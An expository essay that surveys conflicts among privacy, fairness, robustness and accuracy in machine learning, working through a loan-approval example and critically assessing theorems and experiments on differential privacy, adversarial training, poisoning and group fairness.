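# Conflicts among privacy, fairness, robustness and accuracy in machine learning, and what they predict for helpful, honest and harmless AI

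## What the four properties mean and what counts as a conflict

The field of trustworthy machine learning studies models that people can rely on for more than correct answers. A hospital, court or bank typically wants its model to be accurate, to protect the people in its training data, to treat social groups alike and to withstand manipulated inputs. Researchers have built methods for each of these goals, but have repeatedly found that a method for one can set back another. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality*, compared five such properties and gave examples, for every pair, of each property harming the other. How much of that harm is unavoidable depends heavily on how "private", "fair" and "robust" are defined, and on what kind of evidence supports each claimed trade-off.

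### The bank and its classifier

A bank must decide which applicants get a loan. It has records of past borrowers, each listing features (income, debts, years in the job) and a label (repaid or defaulted). The bank uses these records to train a classifier, a function that takes an applicant's features and predicts a label. It approves every applicant whose predicted label is "repaid".

The function contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written θ. Training searches for parameters that make the loss small, where the loss is a number that grows as the predictions miss the recorded labels. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which draws a small random batch of records, computes the gradient (the direction in which changing θ raises the loss fastest), takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats this thousands of times. Accuracy is the share of applicants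 outside the training records whom the classifier labels correctly.

### Fairness between groups

Suppose 200 new applicants come from two groups, A and B, and the bank could later learn who would have repaid. The figures are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 80 | 50 |
| Approved, of those who would repay | 72 (90%) | 45 (90%) |
| Approved, of those who would default | 2 of 20 (10%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
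| Approved overall | 74% | 65% |
| Classified correctly | 90% | 75% |

Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in every group, and this classifier fails it, with rates of 74% and 65%. Equal opportunity requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group. The classifier meets this requirement, since both rates are 90%. Equalized odds also requires that people who would default be wrongly approved at the same rate in every group. The classifier fails this condition, with rates of 10% and 40%. The accuracy gap is the difference between the groups in the share of people classified correctly, which is 15 percentage points here.

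Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. A bank could satisfy parity by approving creditworthy people in group A and carelessly picking an equal share of people in group B. A bank with perfect foresight would violate parity, because it would approve 80% of one group and 50% of the other. Such a bank would always satisfy equal opportunity and equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues also argue that deleting the group column from the records doesn't solve the problem, since other features, such as postcode, often encode the same information.

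### Privacy of the people in the records

A past borrower might worry that the finished classifier reveals something about her. Some of what it reveals is harmless and is what it was built to learn, namely general patterns in the population, such as that people with heavy debts default more often. Strobel and Shokri (2022), in *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, count as a privacy violation anything an observer learns about one record beyond such patterns.

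Differential privacy turns this idea into a guarantee. Let M be the whole training procedure, which includes some randomness, let D be the bank's records, and let D′ be the same records with one person's added or removed. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

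With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the factor e^ε is about 2.7. If training without the borrower's record has a 10% chance of producing a classifier that refuses her brother, then training with it has at most a 27% chance. The inequality also holds with the two cases swapped, so the chance is at least 3.7%. Pure differential privacy sets δ to zero, while the approximate version allows a small positive δ. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) describe δ as the probability that the pure guarantee breaks, and they advise keeping it below one divided by the number of records. Nothing anyone does later with the finished model can weaken the guarantee. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says that large technology companies and the Census Bureau have deployed differential privacy successfully.

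The standard way to train a neural network under this guarantee is DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues set out in the same paper. It changes ordinary SGD in two places. For each record i in a random batch of expected size L, the bank computes a separate gradient g_i and, if its length exceeds a threshold C, shortens it to length C. It then adds up the clipped gradients, adds random Gaussian noise, divides by L and takes a step of size η:

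$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{L}\left(\sum_{i} \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \lVert g_i\rVert / C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right).$$

Clipping limits how much any one borrower can change the parameters, and noise proportional to that limit hides the borrower's influence. The clipping threshold C is hard to choose. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) points out that a high threshold requires so much noise that the model may become useless, while a low one clips many gradients. Clipping also tends to affect small or difficult groups most. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that DP-SGD often performs significantly worse and is very sensitive to its settings. Researchers still build on it, though. For instance, *Lap2* (2026) revisits a version with Laplace noise.

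Each step of training loses some privacy, and the estimate of the total loss depends heavily on how the steps are added up. Abadi and colleagues analyzed a run of 10,000 steps, each on about 1% of the records, with σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001. The best earlier theorem gave ε ≈ 9.34, while their own method, the moments accountant, gave ε ≈ 1.26 for the same algorithm and noise. A published ε is therefore an upper limit on leakage, and a loose analysis can make privacy appear to require a greater sacrifice than it does.

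Researchers can also measure leakage directly, through membership inference. In Strobel and Shokri's version, an attacker is given a classifier and guesses whether it was trained with or without a certain person's record, with all other training data the same. Random guessing is right half the time. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues had the attacker train imitation models on known records, then use them to learn how a model's outputs differ between records in its training data and other records. A simpler attack, which guesses "member" whenever the model is very confident, does nearly as well. Song, Shokri and Mittal mostly used this simpler attack in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019).

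The guarantee puts an upper bound on the best attacker's success rate, and an actual attack puts a lower bound on it. If the two worlds are equally likely, pure differential privacy caps the success rate at e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% for ε = 1. For ε = 8 the cap is above 99.9%, so the guarantee formally rules out almost nothing, although real attackers may fall far short of the cap. A failed attack proves little because, as Cresswell notes, a stronger one could always exist.

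### Two meanings of robustness

An applicant whom the bank would refuse might close an unused credit card, or round her income up by 2%, and find that the answer flips. Adversarial robustness is the ability to stay correct under such changes, as long as they remain within a stated limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, begin by writing the limit down as a set 𝒮 of permitted changes. For the bank, 𝒮 might allow every numerical feature to move by at most 2%. Training then aims at

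$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right],$$

where x is an applicant's features, y the true label, L the loss, and δ now a change to the input (it has nothing to do with the δ of differential privacy). The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the permitted change that does the most damage. The outer minimum is the bank's: choose parameters for which even that damage is small.

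In practice, training alternates between the two problems, a method called adversarial training. For each record in a batch, the trainer alters the input in several small steps that raise the loss, moving it back inside 𝒮 whenever it leaves. The trainer then performs an ordinary SGD update on the altered records. Researchers measure clean accuracy on unaltered inputs and robust accuracy on inputs that an attacker has altered. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained had a robust accuracy of 46% against their strongest attacks.

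A truly small inner maximum would guarantee that no permitted change fools the classifier, but for a neural network nobody can be sure of having found the maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around some inputs and always ended at similar losses, which led them to think that better attacks of the same type are hard to find. This is good evidence but not proof. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST report by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), recounts how stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an optimistic figure, as is a privacy estimate based on a failed membership attack, because a stronger attack might succeed.

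"Robust" can also describe resistance to poisoning, the manipulation of training data. For example, a fraud ring might plant invented borrowers in the bank's records, all with spotless histories and the same employer, so that the next classifier rates anyone who names that employer as a good risk. Manipulating the inputs to a finished model is called evasion. A training procedure that resists poisoning does not necessarily produce a classifier that resists evasion.

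The difference matters because the two kinds of robustness relate to privacy differently. Strobel and Shokri argue that resistance to poisoning fits well with differential privacy, since both limit how much the result can depend on a few training records. They report that adversarial training, which addresses evasion, conflicts with privacy. It forces the classifier to give consistent answers in a small region around each training record, which increases that record's influence and makes its presence easier to detect. Claims that robustness supports privacy and that it harms privacy may therefore both be right, and a result about one kind of robustness is not evidence about the other.

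### Four claims that share a name

A bank that ignores its records and refuses every applicant has perfect differential privacy. It satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds because it approves no one, and it is robust because no change to an application can alter its decision. Its accuracy still differs by 30 points between groups, at 20% for group A and 50% for group B. Most of the properties are therefore easy to satisfy if accuracy doesn't matter, and a conflict between two of them usually means a conflict at some useful level of accuracy. Researchers use "trade-off" for quite different findings about such conflicts. The wording varies even within NIST. Vassilev and colleagues write in their report that it "may not be possible" to maximize all the attributes of trustworthy AI at once, while Vassilev writes on a slide that it "is impossible".

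An impossibility theorem would justify saying flatly that two properties conflict under the conditions it names. In the bank's case, if 80% of group A and 50% of group B would repay, no classifier can be perfectly accurate and satisfy demographic parity, so there is no need to test more algorithms. The conditions still need checking because they often require something to hold exactly or for every possible dataset. A theorem that rules out exact equality may allow near-equality with little loss in the other property. Strobel and Shokri cite a theorem of this sort about differential privacy and exact group fairness.

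A lower bound gives the minimum error that a fairness condition forces. Demographic parity requires the bank to approve the same number, r, in each group of 100. If r is between 50 and 80, the bank must refuse at least 80 − r people in group A who would repay and approve at least r − 50 people in group B who would default. That makes at least 30 mistakes in total, and any r outside that range makes more. No classifier with demographic parity can therefore exceed 85% accuracy on these applicants. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proves a similar bound for a different fairness condition, that similar people receive similar decisions. The error of any rule that meets this condition grows with the complexity (the "doubling dimension") of the measure of similarity.

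Still, a lower bound does not imply that a given bank must lose accuracy to reach parity. The classifier in the table labels 165 of the 200 applicants correctly, and parity permits up to 170, so better features or a better method might give the bank both parity and higher accuracy than it has now. The bound forces a loss of accuracy only when a classifier is already close to the limit.

Much of the evidence comes from applying a method meant to improve one property and measuring its side effects on another, as Song, Shokri and Mittal did when they ran membership inference against adversarially trained image classifiers. Such a result applies only to the method, data and attack tested. It is enough to refute the claim that the method is harmless, and it gives practitioners good reason to check for the side effect, but it doesn't establish that every method would have it. Strobel and Shokri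 found the side effect across the robust training methods of their day and still called it unclear whether the conflict was fundamental. Cresswell's pairwise catalogue mostly collects findings of this kind, and he set out to list the harmful interactions while acknowledging that helpful ones exist. The catalogue is strong evidence that side effects are common but much weaker evidence that they are inevitable.

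Experimenters can also train many models with different settings and plot, say, clean accuracy against robust accuracy. The Pareto frontier consists of the models that no other model in the plot beats on one property without doing worse on the other. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that researchers compare new defences on such plots. A bank whose classifier lies inside the frontier can improve one property without worsening the other. If its classifier is on the frontier, the bank has to choose which property to favour, and it usually can't settle that choice mathematically. An experimental frontier shows the best that known methods have achieved so far. The true limit lies on it or beyond it, and a new algorithm or a larger dataset can push the frontier outward.

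Researchers who agree on these definitions still interpret the evidence differently. Some think the conflicts are inherent in the requirements. Others attribute them to current methods, scarce data and needlessly strict definitions. Still others argue that privacy, fairness and robustness share a common structure, so work on one can support the others.

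## The view that the conflicts are inherent

On one view, the conflicts follow from the requirements themselves, so no better algorithm will remove them. Its supporters rely on theorems that cover every possible classifier. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) extends the claim to helpfulness and harmlessness.

### The constrained optimum

The most general argument needs almost no mathematics. Let H be the set of all classifiers the bank could use, and let F be the ones that also meet some further requirement, such as demographic parity. Every classifier in F also belongs to H, so

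$$\max_{h \in F} \text{accuracy}(h) \;\le\; \max_{h \in H} \text{accuracy}(h).$$

The two sides are equal only if one of the most accurate classifiers in H already meets the requirement. Otherwise the requirement lowers the highest accuracy the bank can achieve, whatever search method it uses. The same reasoning applies to robustness, and a separate theorem describes data for which the loss of accuracy is large. It also applies to privacy if H contains training procedures instead of finished classifiers.

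The inequality is beyond dispute, but it concerns the best possible classifier, which a bank with limited records rarely has. A requirement might even improve the classifier the bank trains, by keeping it from learning accidental patterns in the records. The inequality also doesn't establish how much accuracy is lost, which has to be worked out for each requirement.

Suppose groups A and B are equal in size, 60% of A and 30% of B would repay, and the bank has a perfect predictor. A perfect predictor always satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds, so requiring them doesn't reduce accuracy. Requiring demographic parity does, as it did with repayment rates of 80% and 50%. The rates again differ by 30 points, so the average error is again at least 15%.

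How much fairness reduces performance therefore depends on how fairness is defined, even with the same applicants and predictor. The calculation also treats the recorded labels as true, an assumption critics dispute where the labels are biased.

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved the general form of the bound in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. Under demographic parity, the error rates of the two groups sum to at least the difference between their repayment rates. In the example, any shared approval rate between 30% and 60% reaches this minimum, but the rate chosen determines which applicants the bank misjudges. At 30%, the bank refuses half of the creditworthy applicants in group A. At 60%, it lends to 30 of every 70 group B applicants who will default.

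The overall error rate also depends on the sizes of the groups. If group B made up only a tenth of the applicants, the bank could approve 60% of both groups, make all its mistakes in group B and err on just 3% of applicants overall. Accepting approximate parity, with approval rates that differ by up to 10 points, would also lower the minimum sum of the error rates from 30 points to 20.

Zhao and Gordon also measured the loss of accuracy on data from the 1994 US census, using a neural network to predict whether an adult earns at least $50,000 a year. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn that much, so exact parity forces the error rates for men and women to sum to at least 19.7 points. An ordinary network's error rates already summed to 27.5 points. Zhao and Gordon then added a second network to predict each person's gender from the first network's internal features, and penalized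 the first network when the second succeeded. A fairly strong penalty shrank the gap in positive predictions from 18.9 points to 3.2, while raising the overall error only from 15.7% to 16.6%. A penalty ten times stronger narrowed the gap only slightly further, to 2.8 points, and raised the error to 20.1%.

Most of the improvement in parity therefore required little loss of accuracy, but the last fraction of a point required a very large loss. The theorem can't explain this pattern, because the networks' errors were above the theoretical minimum throughout.

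### Populations where equal opportunity is costly

Real banks don't have perfect predictors. Two applicants with identical files may behave differently, so the most a classifier can learn from a file is the probability q that the applicant will repay. The most accurate rule approves everyone whose q is above one half. In the 60% and 30% example, equal opportunity required no loss of accuracy because every q was either 0 or 1.

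Once q can take other values, the cost can be as high as it could possibly be. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021), in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, proved that for some populations the most accurate classifier with exact equal opportunity is a trivial one, which gives every applicant the same answer. Earlier theorems had reached this conclusion only by requiring differential privacy as well. One of their examples, scaled up to 800 applicants and with invented descriptions, looks like this:

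| Applicants | Number | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, short work history | 300 | 135 (45%) | 165 |
| Group A, long work history | 100 | 75 (75%) | 25 |
| Group B, short work history | 200 | 150 (75%) | 50 |
| Group B, long work history | 200 | 160 (80%) | 40 |

A bank that approves everyone is right about 520 of the 800 people, or 65%. The most accurate rule refuses only the 300 people in group A with short work histories, and is right about 550 people, or 68.75%. But it approves just 75 of the 210 people in group A who would repay, compared with all 310 who would repay in group B.

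Refusing those 300 people gains the bank 30 correct decisions, because it avoids 165 defaulters and loses 135 good borrowers. But it also refuses 64% of the good borrowers in group A, so under equal opportunity the bank must refuse 64% of those in group B, about 199 people. At best, that loses about 137 correct decisions. Refusing only some of the 300 doesn't help, since the losses in group B are always more than four times the gain. The bank therefore does best by approving everyone, even if its classifier can use group membership or make random decisions.

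The general construction works in the same way. It divides group A into a risky part, whose members repay with probability q₁ below one half, and a safe part. Everyone in group B repays with probability q₃ above one half. Let p₃ be group B's share of all applicants, and let g be the share of all applicants who belong to group A and would repay. If the bank refuses enough risky applicants to shut out a fraction s of group A's good borrowers, then

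$$\text{gain in group A} = s\,\frac{g}{q_1}(1 - 2q_1), \qquad \text{loss in group B} = s\,p_3(2q_3 - 1).$$

Pinzón and colleagues choose numbers for which g/q₁ < p₃ and q₁ + q₃ ≥ 1, which makes the loss exceed the gain for every s. The first condition means that group A contains few good borrowers relative to the size of group B. The second means that approving people in group B is at least as likely to be correct as refusing the risky part of group A. The population in the table doesn't meet the first condition (g/q₁ is 0.58 and p₃ is 0.5) but still has the problem, so the two conditions don't cover every bad case.

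In this example, falling to trivial accuracy loses the bank only 3.75 percentage points, because the best unrestricted classifier was only that much better than approving everyone. The loss is not mainly due to requiring exact equality, since allowing a gap of 10 points between the groups' chances raises the bank's best accuracy only to about 65.6%.

The theorem shows that such populations exist, but not that they are common. Pinzón and colleagues also prove that equal opportunity is compatible with better than trivial accuracy whenever each group contains some people with q above one half and some with q below it. Group B in the table fails this condition because it has nobody below one half. Many lenders' applicants probably meet it, but the guaranteed improvement over a trivial classifier may be tiny. A longer version, *On the incompatibility of accuracy and equal opportunity* (Pinzón,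 Palamidessi and colleagues, 2023), works out exactly when the two are compatible and reports an incompatible case in a variant of the census data that Zhao and Gordon used. It is still an open question whether every incompatible population must already be unfair in some sense. If so, the large loss of accuracy would be less of an objection to equal opportunity, because it would be a sign of existing unfairness.

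### Disparity from the task, the model and the sample

In the preprint *No-Free-Fairness* (June 2026), the computer scientist Than argues that disparity arises under much broader conditions than in these populations, which a critic could dismiss as contrived. Let a(h) be the average harm from a decision rule h to everyone, where harms include errors and are never negative, and let a_b(h) be its average harm to one group, b. Than compares groups by the ratio R, the average harm to everyone outside group b divided by a_b(h), so R = 1 means parity.

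Than's theorem about the task assumes that even the best possible rule, h*, has some cost for group b, perhaps because its members' files predict repayment poorly. Every rule with R ≤ 1 then satisfies

$$a(h) \ge R \, a_b(h^*),$$

and a somewhat weaker bound holds when R is above 1. The proof is short. The overall cost is a weighted average of a_b(h) and R·a_b(h), so it can't be below the smaller of them, and a_b(h) can't be below a_b(h*).

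Suppose group b makes up a tenth of a bank's applicants, and the best rule errs on 20% of them and 2% of everyone else, for an overall error of 3.8%. Since no rule can do better on group b, the bank can equalize the error rates only by erring on at least 20% of all applicants. This is a strong case against insisting on equal error rates when one group is harder to predict.

The assumption is mild for error rates, since real predictions are hardly ever perfect. But Than also lists demographic parity among the definitions the framework covers, counting each approval as one. A rule that approves nobody brings that count to zero, so the assumption fails and the theorem doesn't apply. The assumption also fails when only wrongful refusals are counted, because a bank can eliminate them by approving everyone.

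A second theorem replaces the best possible rule with the best one that a given type of model can express. If a bank uses only simple scoring formulas and none of them works well for group b, the same inequality holds however much data the bank collects. Than notes that a richer model could reduce the conflict, so the limit comes from the bank's choice of model.

Than's remaining theorem concerns ideal data, where the labels contain no errors and some rule predicts them perfectly. The proof gives everyone in group b the same label. It divides everyone else into at least twice as many cells as there are training records and labels each cell by coin flip. The records cover at most half of the cells, and the learner can only guess the labels of the rest, so its expected error outside group b is at least 25%. Than infers that R is at least 1/4 on average when its denominator is not allowed to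 fall below a small constant c.

This result is much weaker than the paper's summary, which is that finite samples alone make disparity unavoidable. A lower bound of 1/4 on the ratio doesn't rule out parity, which is a ratio of 1. The paper attributes the disparity to the scarcity of records from small groups, but in the proof the people with the higher error are those with complicated labels, who may be the large majority.

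The claim about the number of records needed is a corollary of this theorem. By this corollary, the worst-case expected error is at least c(1 − p_b)/4, where p_b is group b's share of the population. Than interprets c as a measure of how strictly the bank enforces fairness. If c shrinks only as fast as 1/log n, where n is the number of records, then an error of ν requires a number of records that grows exponentially in 1/ν. But the corollary places no fairness requirement on the learner, and the learner's error doesn't depend on c. Setting c to 1 gives a worst-case error of at least (1 − p_b)/4 for any number of records. The corollary therefore amounts to the familiar fact that no learner does well on every problem, and it doesn't show that fairness requires exponentially more records.

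Than also acknowledges that the analysis deals with ratios and mostly with worst cases, that it leaves out settings where decisions influence future data, and that the severity of the effects in real applications is still an open empirical question.

### Large models trained on people's data

In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) make the most far-reaching case that the conflicts are inherent. They argue that the large models behind chatbots and recommendation systems can't be highly accurate while also protecting users' privacy and resisting poisoned training data.

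They begin with where the data come from. They estimate that all the world's books hold about 10¹³ words, while a billion people who each type a page a day produce 10¹⁵ words in a decade. Developers are therefore tempted to train on unchecked text, some of it private and some of it written by fake accounts. The people who write this text also differ. For example, they would complete a sentence about the greatest tennis player of all time with different names, and no single answer fits them all.

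At each training step, the data from each of these N users yield a gradient, a vector with one entry for each of the model's d parameters, and training updates the parameters using the average of the N gradients. Private training has to hide each user's effect on that average, and training that resists poisoning has to keep malicious users from shifting it far. Both tasks are forms of mean estimation, which statisticians have studied for decades.

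For privacy, El-Mhamdi and colleagues adapt an earlier theorem. If each user's vector has length at most Δ, then for every (ε, δ)-differentially private estimate of the mean there is some input on which the expected squared error is at least of the order of

$$k(\varepsilon, \delta)\,\frac{d\,\Delta^2}{N^2 (\log 2d)^4},$$

where k never increases as the guarantee gets weaker. The guarantee here covers everything a user has contributed, which is stricter than protecting each record separately. El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider protection of single records inadequate for text. With ε = 3, if a user repeats a secret in five emails, the factor e^ε grows to e¹⁵ by simple addition, which is more than three million. They expect Δ to grow like √d, so that the bound becomes roughly d²/N², and they conclude that accuracy requires far more users than parameters. No developer can meet that condition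 with trillions of parameters.

Their proof for poisoning is short. Suppose exactly f of the N users are malicious, and all users send vectors on one line, N − f of them at −Δ and f at +Δ. If the malicious users are the ones at +Δ, the honest mean is −Δ. If they are among those at −Δ, the honest mean is higher by 2fΔ/(N − f). The data are identical in both cases, so any estimate of the honest mean must be off by at least fΔ/(N − f) in one of them. With one malicious user in a thousand, d = 10¹² parameters and Δ = √d, the squared error is at least about a million.

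These bounds are theorems about averages, and only part of the step from averages to large models has been proved. Some learning problems consist only of finding an average, so an algorithm guaranteed to train any model securely must also estimate averages securely. The impossibility therefore applies to all-purpose algorithms, but not necessarily to a particular language model, whose data may be easier than the worst case. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue only that secure training is very unlikely to be easier than secure averaging. The growth of Δ with √d is also expected, not proved, and the premise that the highest accuracy requires memorizing the training data rests on experiments and partial theory.

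The large numbers also depend on the scale used to measure error. A squared error of a million is a distance of 1,000, but under the same assumptions a single user's vector can be a million units long. The malicious users have shifted the average by a thousandth of that length, and the theorem doesn't establish whether such a shift would damage the model. Dividing the privacy bound by Δ² gives d/N², leaving aside the logarithm and the factor k. This is small once N is well above √d. For 10¹² parameters, one private average would then need well over a million users, instead of over a trillion. Training needs many such averages, so the true requirement would be higher, but these formulas don't show that it is unattainable.

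The argument also depends on users differing from one another. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite proofs that training can withstand poisoning if most users are honest and each supplies plenty of data from the same distribution. They expect such training to be private as well, because no user's data would stand out. They consider such uniformity unrealistic for language, but note that different people usually label the same image the same way. Their case is therefore much stronger for a model that learns from people's opinions and private messages than for one that learns to recognize objects in photographs.

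## The view that the conflicts come from methods, data and definitions

Other researchers accept the theorems but doubt that they explain most of the losses practitioners see. A proof that covers every possible dataset, or only the worst one, reveals little about a particular bank's records. When a bank's model loses accuracy after the bank adds a fairness penalty or switches to DP-SGD, the loss may come from that training method rather than from fairness or privacy itself. Before calling a conflict inherent, these researchers want to know how the bank measured accuracy, how strictly it defined fairness or privacy, and which algorithm it used.

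People who hold this view point out that some lower bounds shrink as datasets grow, that pre-training can recover accuracy that private training loses, and that robustness may require little loss of accuracy when classes of images lie far apart. Their arguments about labels and definitions mostly concern fairness.

### Accuracy against biased labels

In an invented example, a bank trains its classifier on its loan officers' past decisions, because it never learned whether the people they refused would have repaid. Groups A and B each contain 100 applicants, and in each group 60 would repay. The officers judged everyone correctly except 20 good borrowers in group B, whom they refused for renting their homes, though they didn't hold renting against anyone in group A. The bank can either copy the officers' decisions or approve the 60 good borrowers in each group.

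| | Copies the officers | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A | 60 | 60 |
| Approved in group B | 40 | 60 |
| Accuracy against the officers' decisions | 100% | 90% |
| Accuracy against true repayment | 90% | 100% |

Parity raises accuracy by ten points, but appears to lower it by ten when measured against the records. Zhao and Gordon's bound still holds. The recorded approval rates differ by 20 points, so parity must produce an average error of at least 10% against the records, but every one of those errors corrects a mistake by the officers.

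Wick, Panda and Tristan, in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), object that researchers cite biased labels as a reason to build fair models, then treat the same labels as the truth when they measure accuracy. Real datasets don't include unbiased labels to compare against, so the three simulated them. In some experiments they generated all the data, making the true labels independent of group membership. In others they started from COMPAS, a set of criminal records from a Florida county, and treated its two-year reoffending labels as true. They removed records until both groups had the same reoffending rate, then generated biased labels for training.

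They compared an ordinary classifier with three that enforce demographic parity in different ways. The fair classifiers sometimes scored worse than the ordinary one when tested against the biased labels, but they scored better against the true labels, by a margin that grew as the training labels became more biased.

One of the three methods penalizes the squared difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities, computed on extra records that have no labels. This helped when the training records were also a skewed sample, with too few positive examples from the protected group. The ordinary classifier became unfair to that group, while the two methods that enforced parity on the training records overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. The method that used unlabelled records kept the approval rates nearly equal and was more accurate than the ordinary classifier, even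 when measured against the biased labels.

The reviews published by the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2019) include the objections that this method assumes the unlabelled data are fair and that the experiments analyse no real datasets. Wick and colleagues replied that real data lack the quantities they needed to observe, so simulation was the only way to study the question. The reviewers accepted the paper for its ideas but remained dissatisfied with its execution.

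The reply is fair, but it also means that the experiments can't establish how often real labels are biased enough for the argument to work. Suppose that only 45 people in group B would repay, and that the officers wrongly refused 5 of them. The records contain the same number of approvals as before, but parity now requires at least 15 mistakes, compared with 5 for copying the officers. In this example, parity can raise true accuracy only if biased decisions account for more than half of the recorded gap. Similarly, when Wick and colleagues left the real difference between the COMPAS groups in place, enforcing fairness reduced accuracy at low levels of label bias and improved it at high ones. A bank can't tell from the officers' decisions alone which situation it is in. To find out, it would have to lend to some of the people the officers would refuse and see whether they repay.

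Parity also determines how many people the bank approves, but not which ones. If the bank in the first example reached parity by approving 20 people at random from the 60 refused in group B, it would pick about 7 good borrowers and 13 future defaulters, and its true accuracy would fall from 90% to about 87%. To gain from parity, the bank needs features that still identify the good borrowers the officers turned away.

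### Noisier features with correct labels

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, take the labels as correct and locate the bias in the features. In their example, an exam score predicts whether someone is qualified, and half of each group is. Qualified people average 4 in both groups. Unqualified people average 0 in group A and 1 in group B, so the exam separates the two kinds of people less cleanly in group B. Scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, which gives these error rates:

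| | Qualified people refused | Unqualified people accepted | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, most accurate cutoff (2) | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Group B, most accurate cutoff (2.5) | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Group B, equal opportunity (2) | 2.3% | 15.9% | 9.1% |
| Group B, equal opportunity with a second test | 2.3% | 12.3% | 7.3% |

Equal opportunity raises group B's error from 6.7% to 9.1%. The alternative, raising group A's cutoff to 2.5, makes decisions about group A less accurate and helps nobody in group B.

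Dutta and colleagues measure how well the features separate a group by its Chernoff information. If P₀ and P₁ are the distributions of features for unqualified and qualified people, it is

$$C(P_0, P_1) = -\min_{0<u<1} \log \sum_x P_0(x)^{1-u} P_1(x)^u,$$

and a higher value means that the best classifier makes fewer mistakes. It is 2 for group A and 9/8 for group B. They prove that when the two values differ, the most accurate classifiers violate equal opportunity, at least when one compares the exponents that approximate the error rates and not the rates themselves.

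Dutta and colleagues' main theorem is that group B always has an "ideal" pair of distributions for which the fair cutoff is also the most accurate. In the example, moving the average score of unqualified people in group B from 1 to 0 is enough. The cutoff of 2 would then misclassify only 2.3% of the group. They conclude that researchers should measure accuracy on such ideal data instead of the data they have.

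This supports the view less strongly than the argument about labels does. Ideal distributions exist whether the noisier scores come from past discrimination or from something else, so their existence isn't evidence of bias, and Dutta and colleagues note that they needn't be unique. More importantly, the labels here are correct. An employer who uses the fair cutoff accepts 15.9% of the unqualified people in group B, and those people are unqualified however the employer measures accuracy.

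Their other proposal does reduce the real loss. The last row of the table adds a second test, on which unqualified people in group B average 1 and qualified people average 2. Dutta and colleagues prove that a new feature improves separation exactly when it carries information about the label that the existing features lack. They acknowledge that extra tests for one group can be a burden, and suggest that an institution could give them to everyone.

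### Exact and approximate equality

Trade-offs can depend on definitions as well as data. In *Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis for Machine Learning Fairness*, Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested 12 fairness methods on three datasets and found that the choice of fairness measure can greatly change which trade-offs appear. They also call the trade-off between fairness and robustness inevitable, but experiments on three datasets cannot establish that.

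A well-known theorem, which Chouldechova and Kleinberg's group published independently, concerns a bank that wants three rates to match across groups. These are the false positive rate (FPR, the share of future defaulters it approves), the false negative rate (FNR, the share of good borrowers it refuses) and the precision (the share of approved people who repay). If p is the share of a group who would repay, then

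$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

When p differs between groups, the three rates can't all match unless prediction is perfect. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in group A would repay and 40 of 100 in group B. The bank approves 80% of the good borrowers in each group, which is 40 and 32 people. To get a precision of 80% in both groups, it must also approve 10 future defaulters in group A and 8 in group B, which makes the false positive rates 20% and 13.3%.

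But if the bank approves 9 future defaulters in each group, the precisions are 81.6% and 78.0%, the false positive rates are 18% and 15%, and the false negative rates still match. Every gap is now below four percentage points, which many banks would accept. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that practitioners usually want this kind of approximate equality, and that the theorem is therefore much less restrictive in practice than its reputation suggests.

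They derive a formula for a related case, in which the bank wants similar false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy. Imagine a square that contains every possible pair of false positive and false negative rates. If the groups' repayment rates differ by d and the bank tolerates gaps of up to γ, the share of the square that meets all three conditions is

$$\frac{4\gamma}{d} - \frac{4\gamma^2}{d^2}.$$

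With exact equality, only the diagonal of the square qualifies, where the two error rates are the same. A tolerance of γ widens the diagonal into a band where the error rates can differ by up to 2γ/d, with d being the difference between the groups. If the groups differ by 20 points, 19% of the square qualifies at a tolerance of 1 point and 75% at a tolerance of 5 points. Once γ reaches half of d, the whole square qualifies.

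These percentages are easy to misread. The square includes every useless classifier, and half of the pairs in the band are no better than random guessing. The bank may also have no classifier that achieves a given pair in the band. The whole diagonal qualifies even with exact equality, so imperfect classifiers could always satisfy this version of the problem. The version with precision was impossible for imperfect classifiers. Bell and colleagues had no formula for that version and counted solutions by computer. On a grid with steps of one percentage point, raising the tolerance from 0 to 10 points increased the number of solutions from 3,640 to 199,314.

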